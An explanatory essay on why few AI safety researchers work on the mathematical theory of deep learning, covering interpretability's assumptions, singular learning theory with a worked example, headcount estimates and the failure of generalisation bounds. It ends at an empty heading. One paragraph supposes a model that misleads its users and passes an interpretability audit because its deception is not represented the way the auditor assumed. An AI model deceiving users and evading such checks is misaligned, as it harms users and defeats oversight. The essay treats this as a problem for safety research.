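# Why few researchers work on the theory of deep learning for AI safety, and how commercial AI draws them elsewhere

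## What is being claimed?

Deep learning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) that builds systems out of neural networks, underlies nearly every prominent AI system of the 2020s. Engineers know how to train these networks to do useful things, but they know much less about why the training works or what a finished network has learned. Some researchers in AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, think a mathematical theory of deep learning would help, and they worry that too few people in their field are building one. One explanation is that few people have both the mathematical skill for such a theory and the willingness to do slow work on how networks work internally, and that the profits of commercial AI draw many of these people into other work.

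### Networks, theory and interpretability

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, its parameters. It takes an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, passes it through a series of simple operations and produces an output, such as a label or a guess at the next word. Training sets the parameters. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, break a training run into four ingredients: an architecture, which is the arrangement of the operations; a dataset of examples; a task, in the form of a loss $L$ that measures how badly the network does on the examples; and a learning rule. The simplest learning rule is gradient descent:

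$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \nabla L(\theta_t)$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the full list of parameters after $t$ steps, $\nabla L$ is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and $\eta$ sets the step size. So each update moves the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and training repeats this many times.

A researcher can record every parameter and every gradient in this procedure. Simon and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the complex ways the parameters interact with one another and with data that nobody knows how to describe simply.

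Foundation models, such as the language models behind chatbots, are large networks that companies train on broad data and then adapt to many commercial uses. University departments cannot afford to train a leading model. In 2025, that took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars in computing, according to *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, an article in the AI publication Transformer.

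Deep learning theory is mathematical or physics-style work that explains and predicts how neural networks train, what they learn and how well they generalise to examples outside the training data. In *The paper that killed deep learning theory* (2026), the AI safety researcher Lawrence Chan recalls that the term was narrower in 2016 and meant proving bounds on the gap between a network's performance on its training data and on new data. Simon and colleagues want a theory closer to physics and propose calling it "learning mechanics". It would describe training dynamics by predicting aggregate quantities, much as the theory of gases predicts pressure without following each molecule. Another group works on singular learning theory, founded by Sumio Watanabe, which relates a model's learning behaviour to the geometry of its set of best parameters.

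Mechanistic interpretability starts instead with a network that is already trained. Naseem (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment*, describes it as the systematic study of how networks implement algorithms. The field has no agreed formal definition of a "mechanism", but many of its researchers share a working picture, which Simon and colleagues summarise. In this picture, the numbers that flow through a network on a given input encode internal variables, or "features"; successive layers combine features in "circuits"; and the circuits together carry out algorithms that a person can at least partly understand. Simon and colleagues compare interpretability to biology and their own subject to physics. They explain that interpretability has stayed largely qualitative because meaningful categories are hard to capture in formulas. For example, nobody can write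 down a function that tells dogs from cats given only the pixels, which is why people resorted to deep learning.

Interpretability researchers have recently divided over how much to attempt. Some pursue ambitious interpretability, which aims to explain a network fully and reliably, and accept slow progress. Others pursue pragmatic interpretability, building tools that are useful now for particular problems without a full explanation of the network. The claimed shortage of researchers is in ambitious interpretability.

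Long-term safety research aims to keep much more capable future AI systems safe, whether or not it helps a present product. Capabilities research aims mainly to make AI systems more capable. The two are hard to separate in practice. A theorem about how networks learn, for example, could serve either purpose. *SLT for AI safety*, an introduction to the safety uses of singular learning theory, says that as of 2025 the methods for aligning models (getting them to act as people intend) were essentially the same as the methods for making them more capable, and differed mainly in the choice of training data.

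### Why anyone thinks theory would help

Interpretability can produce results that look convincing but mean nothing. The overview of *Foundations of Interpretability*, a workshop the mathematics institute IPAM scheduled for 31 August to 4 September 2026, gives the example of an untrained network, which can yield visually compelling explanations even though it has learned nothing.

The methods also rest on assumptions. Simon and colleagues list four:

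- features correspond to directions in the space of the network's internal activity (linear representability);
- a feature or circuit sits in some identifiable part of the network (locality);
- each feature or circuit matters on only a small fraction of inputs (sparsity);
- complicated computations consist of simpler, modular ones (compositionality).

Suppose an auditor checks whether a model tends to mislead its users by searching its internal activity for a direction that represents deception. This assumes the network represents deception as a direction. If it doesn't, the search finds nothing and the auditor wrongly passes the model. A good theory would let researchers predict for which kinds of training and data each such assumption holds. This is the main way people hope theory would make interpretability reliable, and it matters most for large models, where nobody can check an explanation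 by working through the entire network by hand.

Theory might also explain how mechanisms form during training. Simon and colleagues hope that it could do for interpretability what evolution did for biology. The position paper *You Are What You Eat* (2025) goes further, arguing that alignment needs a deep scientific understanding of how data shapes a model's internal structure and, through it, how the model generalises, because most modern alignment techniques work by shaping the training data. For audiences outside the field, Jesse Hoogland uses the history of steam power. Engineers built steam engines before they had a science of them, and in his talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* (2025) he argues that they needed the science to prevent disasters.

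Some people in AI safety do not share this hope. In *Quick Paper Review*, a 2026 response to Simon and colleagues, Chan objects that learning mechanics offers no prospect of understanding the algorithms that any particular network has learned, let alone a rigorous tool for auditing one. Simon and colleagues partly agree. They expect their theory to be too low-level to settle questions of meaning by itself, and they see it as a foundation for the auditor's tools rather than a replacement. *Nobody’s on the ball on AGI alignment*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, is more dismissive of mathematical approaches in general. It argues that basically all progress in deep learning has come from experiment and intuition, and that alignment will probably come the same way. If so, a shortage of theorists is not a problem.

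### Where the claim comes from

*On Developing a Mathematical Theory of Interpretability*, a post from early 2023, comes close to stating the first half of the claim. It says that many people are putting hope and resources into low-level interpretability, and that the biggest hurdle will be making it work on large models, quickly and reliably. This, it says, "might well require much more sophisticated general theory". The author hedges throughout, and admits in the comments to being more sceptical of mechanistic interpretability than many readers probably are.

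Careful mathematics is slow, and the author warns that the safety community may not be able to count on industry or academia to build the theory. The reason given is a difference in purpose, not a lack of talent. The theory would keep the dangers of powerful AI at its center, and a person can be interested in the science of deep learning without sharing that concern. "The right people have to do the work", the post says. They would make fairly definite bets and stick with them for a while. The work would probably take many serious, experienced researchers many years, and expertise from mainstream academic fields would count. The author does not expect the theory to come from a larger number of inexperienced people on short-term grants.

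Academia has since done more than this might suggest. The IPAM workshop is one sign. Simon and colleagues are another, since most of them work at universities and research institutes and they name safety as one of three reasons for wanting a theory. The other two are scientific curiosity and better engineering, so the author's worry about purpose still applies, though less strongly.

The post's model for success is mathematical physics. The representation theory of Lie groups, roughly the mathematics of continuous symmetry, became so useful to physicists partly because a large community of pure mathematicians had developed it for their own reasons. The author concedes that the comparison may be weak, because physics describes nature, which may suit mathematics better than a large trained network does. One commenter replied that networks are as natural as anything else, and that the work may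 not need new mathematics, since a well-known framework for analysing transformers, the networks behind language models, used only existing tensor algebra. The author answered that a new theorem about familiar objects is still new mathematics. Whether the work needs original theorems affects how scarce the skill is, because far more people can apply tensor algebra than can prove such theorems.

Asked a few months later whether there had been any progress, the author said not really, and that the project had been "a sort of plan B". The author said the main obstacle was the lack of a critical mass of people, followed by the slowness of the work and the scarcity of jobs and funding that would let somebody pursue it without early results. The author also thought that such work was neglected by capabilities researchers and by alignment researchers with short timelines, meaning those who expect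 very powerful AI within a few years.

The post says that industry may not do this work, but it doesn't make the second half of the claim, that industry draws researchers away from it.

*Who aligns the alignment researchers*, another essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a more explicit claim about incentives. It imagines a rational, self-interested researcher who can choose between capabilities and alignment. Investors earn a return on capabilities research, so they put more and more money into it. But the researcher would also rather not die in an AI catastrophe, and the essay estimates the dollar value of that preference. Studies of what people will pay for a small reduction in the risk of death imply a value of roughly $5 million to $8 million for a statistical life, and concern for other people's lives raises the figure. Because the figure is finite, a company could in principle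 outbid it. However, this argument assumes the researcher's motive, and the choice it describes is open to any AI researcher. It would take further evidence to show that companies want theorists in particular.

*The Field of AI Alignment*, a self-described postmortem of the field, explains the neglect of hard problems without mentioning pay. It argues that selection effects favour people who do easy things, whether or not those are the right things to do. This can happen even if nobody is greedy or impatient. A newcomer is more likely to have results after a few months on a tractable project than on a hard one, so the field gradually fills with people who work on tractable projects.

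### Four claims in one

Taken apart, the explanation makes four assertions:

1. Few people in AI safety have the mathematical skill that a theory of deep learning demands.
2. Of those who have the skill, few want to do slow interpretability work.
3. Commercial incentives move such people away from work they would otherwise do.
4. Their move harms long-term safety research.

Whether the first assertion is true depends on whom one counts. The skill could be rare within AI safety but common outside it, since universities have many mathematicians and physicists who have never considered the problem. Fixing the shortage would then depend more on recruitment than on training. If those outsiders learned about the problem and still preferred their own subjects, the second assertion would be true even though mathematical skill was not scarce.

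The word "want" also needs care, because people stay away for different reasons. The 2023 post was written by someone who was plainly drawn to the work but did not take it up, for lack of colleagues and a secure job. Money could remove that obstacle, which is different from a distaste for slow research. Other people stay away because they have concluded that theory will fail. Chan's impression is that the independent safety organisations, except for perhaps three or four research groups, gave up long ago on a theory that would explain deep learning. A researcher who has made that judgement may be both able and patient. *Thoughts on AGI safety from the top* sets out one researcher's reasons for wanting, despite doubts, to work exactly where mechanistic interpretability meets deep learning theory.

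The third assertion is about causes, so a list of people who left for companies would not establish it. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that many researchers feel they have to be in industry to work on the most advanced models. A theorist who leaves for that reason is drawn by the models that commercial money built, though perhaps not by the salary. A theorist who expects human-level AI within two years may drop a ten-year project without any job offer. Someone who never liked slow work and then joins a company is evidence for the second assertion, but should also count toward the third only if the offer changed what they did.

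Whether a theorist's move to commercial AI does harm depends on what would have happened otherwise. Companies might hire every theorist in AI safety and do little damage if the theorists continued the same research there, or if the theory was never going to work. The harm also depends on how many people can do the work. If only twenty can, losing one removes a twentieth of the field, but if thousands can, someone else will probably fill the vacancy. The same harm can occur without any commercial pull, as when a theorist leaves for policy work because time seems short.

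## How small is the community, and what must its members know?

Nobody appears to have counted the people who work on the theory of deep learning for AI safety. Several estimates cover technical AI safety as a whole, and some divide it by research area. They allow a rough guess at the number of theorists, though each measures something different.

### Headcounts

A September 2025 tally put technical AI safety at about 600 full-time equivalents (FTEs) in roughly 70 organisations. (Two people working half-time make one FTE.) The compiler found the organisations through web searches and an AI research tool, looked at their team pages, staff profiles and publications, and guessed intuitively how many FTEs each one had.

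The tally classes about 120 of these FTEs as interpretability researchers. A third of them work at Anthropic, and the tally lists all of Anthropic's safety researchers under that heading. Very few of the organisations exist mainly to develop mathematics about neural networks. The clearest cases are Timaeus, which works on singular learning theory (8 FTEs); the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which tries to formalise explanations of what networks do (4); and Simplex, which studies the geometry of networks' internal representations (2). Together they have 14 FTEs, a little over 2% of all those in the tally.

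Fourteen is surely too low as a count of people. The tally leaves out anyone who works on safety at a university or company but doesn't belong to a recognised safety group, and it omits many Chinese institutes. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a group at Berkeley, estimated that it had 18 technical FTEs, while the tally listed 10. Another reader noticed that the compiler kept revising the figures for earlier years upward, and inferred that the 2025 total might also need to rise by 50% to 100%. Doubling the figure for the three theory groups would still give only 28.

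Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* divides the field by research agenda instead of employer, and gives a headcount range for most agendas. The ranges are wide because the reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry and describe themselves as non-specialists in almost all of the field.

| Agenda | What its researchers try to do | Estimated FTEs |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative alignment | Improve a model's behaviour by further training on its outputs | More than 500 |
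| Reverse engineering | Break a trained network into circuits and work out what each computes | 100–200 |
| Sparse coding | Split a network's internal activity into separate, meaningful features | 50–100 |
| Pragmatic interpretability | Apply simple interpretability tools to particular safety problems | 30–60 |
| Learning dynamics and developmental interpretability | Detect and explain structures as they form in training, often with singular learning theory | 10–50 |
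| Representation structure and geometry | Find simple patterns in how networks represent things | 10–50 |
| Heuristic explanations | Turn explanations of a network into formal objects that yield predictions | 1–10 |

The last three rows are the closest to deep learning theory, and they add up to between 21 and 110. The true figure is probably below 110 because, according to *Methodology*, the review's description of its procedure, the same person can appear under several agendas, and not everyone who studies learning dynamics is a theorist.

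The count can also err by leaving out relevant researchers. The reviewers collected papers that had "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in the title or abstract, along with all the papers of about 120 known safety researchers and a large number of forum posts and links. This search could miss a physicist who worries about AI but writes about infinitely wide networks without using any of those terms. The reviewers asked 50 technical safety researchers to check the parts they knew best, which presumably caught some omissions. They also warn that a person's absence from the review is not strong evidence about that person's relevance.

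Not all mathematical work in AI safety is about deep learning. Researchers in agent foundations study what it means for any system, neural network or not, to have goals, make decisions or trust its own successors. Arb Research estimates that the equivalent of three full-time researchers work on the "learning-theoretic agenda", which aims at a mathematical theory of intelligent agents in general, and between one and ten on a theory of how minds form concepts. A count of people with mathematical skill in AI safety would therefore be higher than a count of deep learning theorists, because some already work on other theories.

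Counting papers gives a different picture of the field from counting staff. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a 2026 project, used a language model to classify the 55,794 papers accepted by three leading machine-learning conferences since 2019, based on their titles and abstracts. The model classed 2,328 as AI safety papers, including 657 on interpretability. The yearly number of safety papers rose from 9 in 2019 to 999 in 2026, with one of that year's three conferences still to come.

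A second pass through the full texts checked for links to any known safety organisation or funder. Five of the nine papers from 2019 had one, compared with 150 of the 954 papers from 2026 whose text was available. The search probably missed about 10% of affiliations, but even so, most of the growth has come from outside the organisations that a staff count would cover. These outside authors are not necessarily long-term safety researchers, because the model classified papers by subject, and an academic may write about interpretability out of curiosity or because it is popular.

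The paper count is less useful for measuring work on theory, because its 17 subject areas include agent foundations (27 papers) but not deep learning theory. A paper on training dynamics would count as interpretability or not count as safety research at all. The count covers conference papers, so it also leaves out preprints, workshop papers and blog posts, where a good deal of safety research appears.

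In the early days of AI safety, most of the field was theory, broadly defined. In the historical record in *A genealogy of AI safety*, foundations and strategy account for 67% of events in 2005–2013 and 6% in 2024–2026. This category covers more philosophy than neural network mathematics, and because the field has grown, the smaller share may represent more people. But most newcomers have gone into empirical work.

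A reasonable guess from all this is that between twenty and a hundred people work on deep learning theory mainly because of AI safety.

### The theorists outside AI safety

Academic deep learning theory is a much larger community, though its size is also uncertain. Simon and colleagues write that the field is "much bigger" than it used to be, because the success of deep learning has attracted people from physics, mathematics, neuroscience and elsewhere, but they give no number. They have a reason to stress this growth, since they are answering the objection that decades of effort should have produced a theory by now if there was one to find.

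Other evidence supports them. Physicists who study learning meet regularly at the Kavli Institute for Theoretical Physics, the Aspen Center for Physics and the Les Houches school in the French Alps. The US National Science Foundation funds an institute for AI and fundamental physics, and the Simons Foundation funds a collaboration on the physics of learning. The paper has 14 authors, who thank more than 40 other people for comments.

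In *Quick Paper Review*, from April 2026, Chan gives his impression that only three or four independent safety groups, meaning those outside universities and the large AI companies, still hope for a theory. The field can grow at universities even as these groups lose interest. He doesn't name them, but Timaeus, ARC and Simplex are plausible candidates, so his number is at least believable.

The statements are also about different things, since Chan was talking about hope for the theory and Simon and colleagues about researchers. Chan thinks most academic AI researchers are also pessimistic about theory, including some who used to work on it. He soon had second thoughts about his verdict, writing as LawrenceC in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*. The next section is about whether the theory deserves more hope than it gets.

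The two communities overlap. Simon and colleagues thank, among others, Hoogland and Lauren Greenspan, who wants to bring methods from quantum field theory into interpretability. Simon's group also regards the singular learning theory group as pursuing the same goal with different tools. Someone looking for safety-relevant theory would therefore find more of it than they would expect from the headcounts.

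### What the work demands

Simon and colleagues say that people need no specific academic background to join them. The only definite prerequisites they list are "a firm grasp of undergraduate mathematics", familiarity with deep learning and a desire to learn. If that is enough, thousands of people in AI and physics departments qualify, and the claim that few people have the mathematical skill looks wrong. But Simon and colleagues are trying to recruit, and solving the problems they set requires more than starting work on them.

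Those problems show what a theorist needs to know. One is whether a real network is best understood as an approximation to an infinitely large one. To study this, a theorist treats the neurons in a very wide layer as a continuous distribution, and the passage through many layers as motion over time, which a differential equation can describe. Another problem is to predict scaling-law exponents, which describe how quickly a model's loss falls as its size, data or computing power increases. That seems to require a description of the statistical structure of language and a theory of how a network learns it.

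Some researchers recommend tools from older fields for work on the theory of deep learning. Statistical physics derives the behaviour of a large system from its many small interacting parts. Random matrix theory derives the overall properties of large tables of random numbers, such as a network's weights before training. Optimisation theory also comes up often. A normal physics degree covers some of this material, but a computer science student may learn almost none of it.

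The work that Arb Research lists under heuristic explanations draws more on theoretical computer science. Suppose a network does something disastrous on one input in a billion. Testing it on a million random inputs would almost certainly find nothing, and the tester could hardly tell whether the true rate was one in a billion or zero. ARC's researchers want a method that estimates the rate by reasoning from the network's weights, with a guarantee that the estimate is at least as accurate as sampling. To develop one, they first have to define formally what counts as an explanation of a network, which is a mathematical problem.

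A theorist also needs engineering skills. Simon and colleagues' first piece of advice is to run experiments often, preferably in every paper, because they show where an assumption fails and turn up new things to explain. This means training networks, changing one ingredient at a time and measuring what happens inside. Small experiments take little time and computing power. Simon and colleagues also warn that conference reviewers tend to reward technical complexity over simple insight, so a newcomer who follows this advice may do better science but have a harder time publishing it.

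Chan doubts that the heavy mathematics is necessary. In the comments on *Quick Paper Review*, he says that toy models of superposition, in which a small network stores more features than it has neurons, have arguably been more productive than all of deep learning theory while using much simpler mathematics. If he is right, the scarce skill may be choosing a revealing toy model, and no degree certifies that skill.

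### An example on the unit square

The central idea of singular learning theory can be drawn in a square, though the theory has a reputation for difficulty. In his talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, Hoogland describes the learning coefficient as a rate at which volume shrinks. The volume is the space around a loss-minimising setting of the parameters where the loss is almost as low, and it shrinks as the definition of "almost" tightens.

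Consider two models with two parameters each, $w_1$ and $w_2$, both between 0 and 1. In each case the correct output is always zero. The first model has a separate input for each parameter and computes $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. If the inputs are independent, with mean zero and variance one, its average squared error is

$$L_A = w_1^2 + w_2^2$$

The second model is about the smallest possible two-layer network. It multiplies a single input by one weight and then by the other, giving $w_2w_1x$, so its average squared error is

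$$L_B = w_1^2\,w_2^2$$

The first model is perfect only at the corner of the square where both parameters are zero. The second is perfect whenever either parameter is zero, which is true along two edges of the square. Hoogland calls this degeneracy, meaning that the parameters can move in some directions without changing the loss.

Now pick a small tolerance $\epsilon$ and measure the area where the loss is below it. For the first model this is a quarter of a disc with radius $\sqrt{\epsilon}$:

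$$\text{Area}_A(\epsilon) = \frac{\pi}{4}\,\epsilon$$

For the second, the condition is $w_1w_2 < \sqrt{\epsilon}$. If $w_1$ is below $\sqrt{\epsilon}$, every value of $w_2$ will do, which gives a strip of area $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. If $w_1$ is larger, $w_2$ must be less than $\sqrt{\epsilon}/w_1$. Adding the two parts gives

$$\text{Area}_B(\epsilon) = \sqrt{\epsilon} + \int_{\sqrt{\epsilon}}^{1} \frac{\sqrt{\epsilon}}{w_1}\,dw_1 = \sqrt{\epsilon}\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1}{\epsilon}\right)$$

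With a tolerance of 0.0001 the areas are about 0.00008 and 0.056, so the second is some 700 times larger. The gap widens as the tolerance shrinks:

| Tolerance $\epsilon$ | Area for $w_1^2+w_2^2$ | Area for $w_1^2w_2^2$ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0079 | 0.33 | 42 |
| 0.0001 | 0.000079 | 0.056 | 710 |
| 0.000001 | 0.00000079 | 0.0079 | 10,000 |

For small tolerances, areas of this kind (volumes, when there are more parameters) follow the pattern

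$$\text{Area}(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\epsilon}\right)^{m-1}$$

where $c$ is a constant, $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient and $m$ is a whole number called the multiplicity. The first model has $\lambda = 1$ and $m = 1$, so there is no logarithm. The second has $\lambda = 1/2$ and $m = 2$. Classical statistics would assign both models half their number of parameters, which is 1, and would treat them as equally complex.

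The logarithm comes from the corner where the two edges of perfect solutions meet. If the loss were just $w_1^2$, with a single edge of perfect solutions, the area at a tolerance of 0.0001 would be exactly 0.01. In the second model, the two tenfold ranges of $w_1$ above 0.01 (0.01 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 1) each add another 0.023, for a total of 0.056. An experimenter who overlooked the logarithm and fitted a plain power law to the last two rows of the table would get an exponent of about 0.43 instead of 0.5.

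Hoogland cautions that a valley's breadth can be misleading, so this does not simply mean that training prefers broad valleys. Dividing the first loss by 1,000 makes its valley much flatter but leaves its learning coefficient at 1. At a tolerance of 0.0001, the valley's area is now 0.079, larger than the second model's 0.056. But at 0.000001, it is only 0.00079, a tenth of the second model's area.

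To connect area with learning, the theory imagines an idealised Bayesian learner, which gives every setting of the parameters a probability according to how well it explains the data. The loss is now the average surprise per example, meaning the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right answer. With $n$ examples, the learner can hardly distinguish settings whose losses differ by less than about $1/n$. The weight it gives to a region therefore depends on the region's best loss and on the volume within $1/n$ of it. Taking the negative logarithm of that weight gives the region's free energy:

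$$F_n \approx nL_n + \lambda\ln n - (m-1)\ln\ln n$$

Here $L_n$ is the region's lowest loss on the $n$ examples. The learner favours the region with the lowest free energy. When two regions fit equally well, this is the one with the smaller learning coefficient, and its advantage grows with the amount of data.

Suppose instead that the region with $\lambda = 1$ fits better than a region with $\lambda = 1/2$ by 0.001 per example. Ignoring constants and the small double-logarithm term, after 1,000 examples the better fit gives an advantage of $1{,}000 \times 0.001 = 1$, while the smaller coefficient gives an advantage of $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln 1{,}000 \approx 3.5$, so the learner ends up with the simpler, less accurate solution. After 10,000 examples the better fit gives an advantage of 10 and the smaller coefficient only 4.6, so the learner ends up with the more accurate solution. The switch comes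 at a little over 4,000 examples. Hoogland compares it to a phase transition such as freezing, and researchers in developmental interpretability look for similar jumps in real networks.

Real networks train by gradient descent, and this derivation does not prove that gradient descent behaves like a Bayesian learner. Hoogland acknowledges this gap, and he checks predictions from the idealised setting against networks trained in the usual way.

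The example also shows roughly what skills the work requires. A good undergraduate can follow the calculation on the square. In a real network, the perfect solutions form a complicated set in a space with millions or billions of dimensions. The general theory uses a deep theorem in algebraic geometry to change coordinates until each piece looks like a product of powers, as $w_1^2w_2^2$ does. Nobody can do that by hand for a language model, so researchers estimate the coefficient by sampling parameters near the trained ones, which takes careful programming and a lot of computing. Finding out what the network learned when the coefficient changed then takes interpretability work.

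### Why "both" matters

The number of people with both the mathematical skill and the willingness to do slow interpretability work depends heavily on whether the two traits tend to occur together.

The United States produces about 4,000 PhDs a year in computer science and electrical engineering. Suppose that 5% of them have the mathematical skill and 5% have the willingness. These percentages are purely illustrative, since nobody has measured either. Each trait alone then belongs to 200 people. If the traits are independent, the number with both is

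$$4{,}000 \times 0.05 \times 0.05 = 10$$

The number of people with both traits could be anywhere from zero, if the traits exclude each other, to 200, if they always coincide. Even a weak correlation of 0.2 between the traits would raise the number from 10 to 48.

Mathematical training could make people either more or less inclined towards slow interpretability work. Anyone who has finished a doctorate in mathematical physics has already spent years on problems that gave no quick results, which suggests patience. But interpretability involves a lot of messy measurement and explanations that may fail the next test, and people who like clean theorems could easily dislike that. People with strong mathematics also have many other slow problems to choose from.

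Ten suitable graduates a year is a lot compared with the existing community. The three theory organisations in the 2025 tally had 14 FTEs between them, so adding ten people a year would double their size in about seventeen months. The calculation also leaves out physics and mathematics departments and every other country. If 5% is anywhere near right, the combination of these two traits is not rare enough to explain why the community is so small.

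A further condition could explain the shortage, since the person must also want to work on AI safety and know that this kind of work exists. If 5% of people met this condition, independently of the others, the ten a year would fall to one every two years. The shortage would then have as much to do with interest and information as with talent, which fits the large number of theorists outside the field.

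The calculation also treats the traits as fixed, but people can learn. In the independent case, 190 graduates a year have the patience but not the mathematics, and another 190 have the reverse. Some of the first group could learn statistical physics in a year or two with a good teacher, but it is harder to say what would change the minds of the second group.

### Routes in, and who supervises

People come to deep learning theory mostly from physics, mathematics and computer science. Physicists have worked on it since the 1980s, when they began to analyse simple neural networks with the methods they used for magnets, and Simon and colleagues regard their project as largely a product of that tradition. Within AI safety, Greenspan and others propose to use renormalisation, a technique for finding out which details of a system stop mattering at larger scales. Greenspan put out a call for collaborators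 in 2025, which Arb Research lists among the year's outputs.

Singular learning theory is the natural entry point to the field for a mathematician. Computer scientists tend to enter through learning theory, which studies how much data a method needs, or complexity theory, which studies how much computation a problem needs. Both ARC and the UK's AI Security Institute can use their skills. The Institute's researchers try to prove that a safety procedure would work given enough data, training time and network capacity. Arb Research estimates that this agenda has five to ten full-time equivalent researchers.

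None of these degrees covers everything. The physicist may never have studied the internals of a trained language model, and the computer scientist may never have calculated a free energy. A newcomer usually has to learn the missing part from somebody, which the small size of the community makes harder. Simon and colleagues tell beginners not to try it alone. They say that reading and conversations with AI systems help a good deal but do not replace human mentorship, and that much of the nuance of a project comes across only in a live talk.

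AI safety as a whole is short of supervisors. Many talented junior researchers are entering the field, but a senior researcher can supervise only a few of them well. Organisations respond by hiring people who can already work independently, and they rely heavily on references from people they trust who have worked with the candidate. Even a very good physicist from outside the field is unlikely to have such a reference.

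Authorship patterns suggest that the field depends on companies for a good part of its training. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* lists MATS, a fellowship programme that pairs newcomers with experienced mentors, as leading the most papers, with 48. Google DeepMind leads 42 but has an author on 107. The project attributes such gaps to company researchers who co-author and mentor work that others lead. These figures cover every kind of safety research, and co-authorship is only a rough sign of mentoring.

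There is less direct evidence for theory, so we have to rely on headcounts. A group of four, such as ARC in the 2025 tally, can take on perhaps a handful of newcomers at a time, even if all four members are willing to teach. Universities have many more people who could supervise the mathematics. A student there will probably learn the statistical physics or geometry well, but will have to find someone else for advice on safety.

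## Has deep learning theory achieved enough to attract researchers?

A student who finds a supervisor may still decide against deep learning theory, because the subject has had a poor reputation for most of the past decade. In an April 2026 podcast from the AI company Imbue, its technology chief, Josh Albrecht, told Jamie Simon and Daniel Kunin that practitioners had come to see theory as "kind of useless or pointless". Albrecht was a friendly interviewer, since Imbue funds Simon's research. *The point of deep learning theory (and this blog)*, the first post on a blog that a theorist started in 2026, lists questions that came up during the theorist's search for a faculty job and afterwards: whether theory has contributed anything to practice, whether the AI companies care about it, and whether the skill is worth learning during a PhD.

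These doubts go back to a real failure.

### The bounds that failed

In the mid-2010s, theorists mostly wanted generalisation bounds, which limit how much worse a model can do on new examples than on its training examples. The simplest bound applies to a learner that picks one function from a finite class $H$ after seeing $n$ independent examples. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every function in the class satisfies

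$$|\text{test error} - \text{training error}| \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln|H| + \ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

For any single function, the two errors are probably close, for the same reason that a large opinion poll is probably accurate. But the more functions the class contains, the more likely it is that one does well on the training data by luck, so the bound grows with the size of the class. Theorists call this approach uniform convergence because the bound covers every function in the class at once.

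Suppose there are 50,000 examples and $\delta$ is 0.05. If a function is fixed by 100 yes-or-no choices, the bound is 0.027, so the test error is within 3 percentage points of the training error. A modest image network has about 1.65 million parameters. Even if each could take only two values, the bound would be 3.4, which is useless because an error rate cannot exceed 1. Subtler measures of complexity existed for infinite classes, but they also gave useless bounds for large networks. Theorists hoped that training reached only a much simpler part of the class.

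Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested this hope by replacing the label of every training image with a random one. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories, one of their networks gave these results:

| Labels in training | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100% | 85.75% |
| Random | 100% | 9.78% |

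The network memorised the random labels perfectly but did no better than guessing on new pictures. A larger network reached 95.20% training accuracy on about a million ImageNet pictures labelled at random from 1,000 categories, although nobody had adjusted its settings for the task. Networks could also fit images of pure noise, and memorising random labels took only a little longer than learning the correct ones.

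The two CIFAR-10 runs differed only in their labels, so a bound that depends just on the architecture, the training procedure and the number of examples must be the same for both. With random labels, the gap between training and test accuracy was about 90 percentage points, so a valid bound must be at least that large. For the network trained on correct labels, such a bound would guarantee a test accuracy of only about 10%, when the actual accuracy was 86%.

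Regularisation, the name for techniques that discourage a model from memorising, might have explained the network's success on new images. But the figures above are for a network without any. Adding two common techniques, randomly cropped images and a penalty on large weights, raised test accuracy from 85.75% to 89.05%, so most of that success clearly came from something else. Ten years later, *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) also concludes from the experiment that deep networks do not have a simple model class, even in an effective sense.

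Theorists could still look for bounds that depended on what a particular network had learned. A network trained on correct labels might end up with smaller weights, or closer to its starting point, than one that had memorised noise. Several groups published bounds of this kind. Then Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, checked how such bounds change with the amount of data. They trained five-layer networks on handwritten digits and found that the test error fell roughly as $n^{-0.43}$, while the bounds grew at least as fast as $n^{0.68}$. With ten times as much data, the networks made about 2.7 times fewer errors, and the bounds got nearly five times worse. (The bounds behaved better when training used larger batches of examples.)

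They also proved that for some simple models, no bound of this type can work. Lawrence Chan explains one case in *the other paper that killed deep learning theory*. Each input has a few coordinates that carry the right answer and very many that carry random noise. A linear classifier trained for one step picks up the signal, but it also memorises the noise in every training example. Its answer is correct when the score is positive. With 100 training examples and a million noise coordinates in each, we can choose the scales so that the signal adds 0.5 to a training example's score and the memorised noise adds 1.

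| Example | Signal | Noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the training set | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 (right) |
| New | 0.5 | about ±0.01 | about 0.5 (right) |
| From the training set, with its noise reversed | 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 (wrong) |

The classifier does almost perfectly on new examples. But reversing the noise in the training set gives an equally likely dataset, and the classifier gets every example in it wrong. So for almost any dataset, training could have produced an excellent classifier that fails on that dataset. A uniform bound has to cover this classifier, so it cannot guarantee a gap between training and test error much smaller than 100 percentage points. This is true even if the bound covers only the good classifiers that training produces. Nagarajan and Kolter add that their result does not rule out uniform convergence for networks trained with explicit regularisation.

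Chan writes in the comments on *Quick Paper Review* that people began abandoning deep learning theory between 2016 and 2018. According to *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022), those who kept trying greatly improved the field's understanding but did not find a satisfactory explanation of why networks generalise. Chan thinks there still isn't one, though one of his readers disagrees and recommends Andrew Gordon Wilson's *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*. A mathematically able student in 2019 had good reasons to choose a different subject, regardless of salaries elsewhere.

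### The case for a revival

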